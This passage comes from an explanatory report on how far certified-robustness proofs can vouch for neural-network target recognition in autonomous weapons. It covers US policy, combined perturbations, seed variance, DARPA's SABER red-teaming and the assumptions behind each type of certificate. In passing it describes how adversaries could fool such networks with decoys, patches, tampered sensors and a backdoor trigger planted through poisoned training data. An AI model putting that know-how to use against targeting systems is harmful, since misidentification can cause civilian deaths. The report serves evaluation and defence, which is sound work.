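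The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive was stricter on paper because its measures were supposed to "ensure" this performance. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, because no test or proof can ensure success against an opponent who adapts.

Senior officials must also approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human input, once before development and again before fielding. A weapon whose software only suggests targets to an operator doesn't need this approval, but it must still be tested.

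The directive may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days in June 2026 to update it. The deadline passed on 3 September and no new text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide. A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could shorten testing, and that opponents might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths. Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that a Senate committee had backed rules that emphasise human judgment but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

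Pentagon AI projects also do not always closely follow the department's written guidelines, according to officials cited in an October report by a congressional watchdog (described in Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for countering camouflage.

The White House memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. In verification, robustness covers only inputs within the perturbation set. A developer could truthfully call a network "certified robust" in the verification sense, and an official could easily take the phrase in the memorandum's broader sense.

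### A share of the test images

When certified accuracy is 35%, close to the CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255, 65 of every 100 test images have no proof that their predicted label is correct and stable.

The percentage also averages over classes, so it can hide differences between them that matter to a legal reviewer. Suppose a test set contains 900 images of tanks and 100 of civilian lorries. If 800 of the tank images have certificates but none of the lorry images do, certified accuracy is still 80%. A reviewer should ask for the figure for each class.

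For civilian vehicles, it would be enough to prove that no allowed change gives the vehicle a military label. This is weaker than proving that a lorry keeps the label "lorry", because a lorry that the network might mistake for a bus would still pass. The verifier could therefore prove the property for more images, and the proofs would be closer to the legal question.

### Field images and live images

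If the test images were a random sample of what the weapon will see, a certified accuracy of 35% on 10,000 images would put certified accuracy in the field between about 34% and 36%, with 95% confidence. If only 60% of field images come from conditions like those in the test, and the tester knows nothing about the rest, the tester can count on only 0.6 × 35%, or 21%. An opponent can lower that figure further by choosing when and where to move.

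A certificate cannot show whether that 60% is right, because it covers changes to an image the tester already has. The Department of Defense directive addresses this problem by requiring officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, that someone will keep monitoring changes in the operating environment and in the data the system receives. A substantial change in the environment, the targets or the expected countermeasures can require a new approval.

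Certifying each live frame avoids the need for a matching test image, but it only proves that the frame's label is stable. A tester can separately measure how often certified labels are correct. If 35 of 100 test images receive a certificate for the right label and five receive one for a wrong label, a certified label is right 87.5% of the time. Adding 20 images of decoys convincing enough to receive certificates for wrong labels lowers the figure to 35 out of 60, or 58%, even though the network is the same and the proofs are equally valid.

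### Changes that occur together

A tank in the field may be seen through haze, tilted in the frame and partly in shadow at the same time. Separate certificates for haze and tilt do not cover that combination.

Suppose the network's margin for a clear, level picture of the tank is 1, and the worst rotation in the certified range and the thickest certified fog each lower it by 0.6. Either change alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so both certificates hold. If the losses add up, the two changes together leave a margin of −0.2, and the network mislabels the tank.

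For rotation by an angle κ and uniform fog that lets through a share t of the light, the statement that needs a proof is

$$f\big(t\,g_x(\kappa) + A(1-t)\big) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } \kappa \in B \text{ and } t \in [t_0, 1],$$

where g_x(κ) is the rotated image, A the brightness of the fog and t₀ the limit for the thickest fog. The allowed pairs of κ and t form a rectangle. The rotation certificate covers only the line where t = 1, and the fog certificate covers only the line where κ = 0. Everything else in the rectangle is unproved.

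The combined loss can also exceed the sum of the separate losses. For example, a network might recognise a tank by either its gun barrel or its tracks. A viewing angle that hides the barrel may cause little loss on its own, as may mud that covers the tracks, because the other feature is still visible. When the two occur together, both features are hidden.

A certificate can cover two successive changes if both are measured in its norm and their combined size is within its radius. For example, if a network has a certified L2 radius of 0.14, a change of length 0.05 followed by one of length 0.08 is covered, because the total length is at most 0.13. But field changes are usually far too large for this to help. This reasoning also fails when the two changes are measured in different norms. Multi-norm certified training aims to give one network certificates in, say, both an L∞ ball and an L2 ball.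 Those certificates cover any image in either ball, but an image that undergoes the largest certified L∞ change and then a further L2 change can lie outside both.

The direct solution is to treat several changes as one perturbation set with several parameters. DeepG's method allows this, but every added parameter multiplies the computation. Super-DeepG's rotation proof takes eight seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Splitting fog density and exposure into ten ranges each would mean repeating that proof 100 times, which would take about 13 minutes per image if every repetition took equally long.

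Randomized smoothing avoids much of this computation because it can draw random values for all the changes at once, but the guarantee still weakens as changes are combined. In the *TSS* results on ImageNet, certified accuracy for four changes together was less than half that for brightness alone, even though the ranges were smaller.

A tester can sometimes build a combined certificate from existing parts. With a fog layer added in front of the network, a verifier could try to prove the label of each of PatchCleanser's 666 masked views across a range of fog densities. If all 666 proofs succeed, the guarantee covers any allowed patch at any fog density in that range. This requires a network small enough for the verifier to handle.

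### Training the same design again

A certified accuracy describes one trained network. Training starts from random numbers, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a different network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies between such networks.

They trained ten small networks on MNIST digits that differed only in the seed, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The table gives results at some of the L∞ radii they tested.

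| Images | Radius ε | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, but the share certified differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst networks. Nobody could have identified the robust networks from their ordinary test scores.

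Much of the spread in the Mars results could be due to chance. With only 100 images, equally robust networks could vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to about 5 points, and most of the Mars figures are not far above that. Chance cannot explain the MNIST figures.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest reported improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Le and Cao's conclusion that such improvements are now unconvincing goes too far, because the networks they tested were small, had no certified training, and were evaluated at radii where the certified share was falling steeply, which magnifies small differences. Still, readers of the surveyed papers can't tell how much of an improvement came from a lucky seed.

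A weapon contains one particular network, and its certificates are valid for the images the developer has verified, however lucky the seed was. But a developer who trains ten networks and chooses the one with the highest certified accuracy should not expect the same score on new images. When Le and Cao split their test images into two halves, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For Mars frost the correlation was as low as 0.31. The developer should therefore measure the chosen network's certified accuracy again on images that were not used to select it.

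Military networks are unlikely to stay fixed for long. The Department of Defense directive requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, which they would need to do when an opponent changes its paint. Every retrained network needs new certificates, and its certified accuracy may differ greatly from the old network's. Recertification can be slow. In Kaulen's benchmark, the images that α,β-CROWN left undecided for one CIFAR-10 network alone would take a single machine more than seven days, although a developer can spread the work over many machines.

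Compressing a network to run on a drone's processor changes it, so the developer has to certify the compressed version. Rounding errors can also make the same verification give different results on different hardware, according to a finding from the 2025 verification competition that Le and Cao cite. They also cite a benchmark by Manino and others, designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

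### The network inside a weapon system

A network's label is one step in a longer process that includes sensors, data links, other software and often an operator. Bastian (2025), who manages DARPA's SABER programme, writes in the slides *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that most academic work ignores both this full system and attacks that are physically possible. The slides show eight points at which an opponent could interfere, for example by poisoning the training data, tampering with the sensors or the stored model, or corrupting the data that reaches the network.

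Norm-ball certificates are relevant if an opponent makes small changes to the image data between the camera and the network. They give little protection against a tampered model. Someone could secretly train a network to label any tank with a yellow triangle on it as a lorry, and its certificates for pictures without the triangle could all be valid. A patch certificate would give more protection against this attack, because a triangle within the assumed patch size cannot change the label of a certified image.

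The planned SABER exercises measure the whole system. For an autonomous ground vehicle, the main measure is average speed, which the red team tries to reduce. For a drone, it is the share of reconnaissance or strike missions that succeed. If a drone completes 80% of its missions without interference and 40% with it, certified accuracy could not show that drop, because the drop depends on how the system combines frames and sensors and on what it does when it is unsure.

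Such tests were hard to arrange when the programme began. According to Bastian, in March 2025 the Pentagon had no testing ground where a red team could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks on AI. The White House memorandum calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if funding is available. It also gives officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI in national security.

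### What certificates add to the evidence

Field tests are also limited, because they cover only the attacks someone thought of trying. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind would succeed. But an adaptive opponent doesn't choose attacks at random, and needs only one to succeed. A patch certificate holds however skilled the opponent is. The directive's standard refers to adaptive adversaries, and testing handles that part of the standard worst.

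Certificates therefore make the most sense for changes that an opponent controls, that have clear limits, and that have too many variations to test, such as a small panel placed on a vehicle. They make less sense for natural haze, because no opponent is searching for the worst density and a reviewer may learn nearly as much from well-chosen samples as from a proof.

Attempts at certification can also reveal faults. If a verifier finds a counterexample at a roll angle of 7° in light haze, the tester can film a vehicle under those conditions and check whether the network fails. A counterexample in a pixel ball is harder to act on, because there may be no way to reproduce it with a camera.

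The third benefit is that a developer has to write down the largest patch, the thickest fog or the widest angle the certificate should cover before computing it. An intelligence officer can check these limits without knowing anything about neural networks. If the certificate covers one panel up to a metre square and new photographs show crews mounting two, the officer knows that the proof no longer applies. The Department of Defense directive calls for a new approval when an autonomous weapon's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already reviewed, and officials can compare the expected countermeasures with the perturbation set the developer wrote down.

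A claim to a reviewer should state the test conditions and the changes the certificate covers. For example, a developer might report that the network correctly labels 80% of 2,000 new thermal images of four vehicle types, filmed at 500 m to 1 km in March. The developer might also report that for 55% of the images, the network provably keeps the correct label under every combination of roll up to 5° and haze down to a stated visibility. The reviewer can then see that summer, other vehicles and longer ranges need separate evidence, which "certified robust to 55%" would not show.

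The table sets out what a reviewer would need to check for each type of certificate.

| Certificate | What it proves | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball, deterministic | The label is the same for every image within distance ε | Sound software and correct handling of rounding | Most field changes, and whether the label is right |
| Norm ball, randomized smoothing | The majority label is the same within an L2 radius, with a chosen confidence | The system uses the vote over noisy copies | Most field changes, and whether the label is right |
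| Geometric, from one picture | The label is the same for every rotation, scaling or camera movement in a range | A flat scene if the camera changes position, and a guess about what lies outside the frame | Surfaces the picture does not show, and angles outside the range |
| Geometric, from a 3D model | The output stays within computed bounds for every camera position in a range | The model matches the real object and scene | Other objects, other scenes and errors in the model |
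| Brightness or fog formula | The label is the same for every value in a range | The formula fits, and for fog the relative distances are known | Patchy fog, moving shadows, raindrops and snow cover |
| Learned change in appearance | The label is the same for every image the generator draws within a radius | The generator's images include the real change | Whether real weather lies inside the set |
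| Patch, certified recovery | The defence returns the right label whatever the patch contains | One patch, no larger than the stated size | Several, larger or scattered patches, and paint over the whole vehicle |
| Patch, certified detection | The defence raises an alarm if a patch changes the label | One patch, no larger than the stated size | False alarms, and alarms that an opponent sets off on purpose |
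| Object detector, hiding attack | At least one box with the right label overlaps the object | One patch of the stated size and shape | The object's exact position, the number of objects and false detections |
| Unfamiliar images | Confidence on an unfamiliar image stays below a limit after small changes | The detector already gives that image a low familiarity score | Decoys that look familiar |
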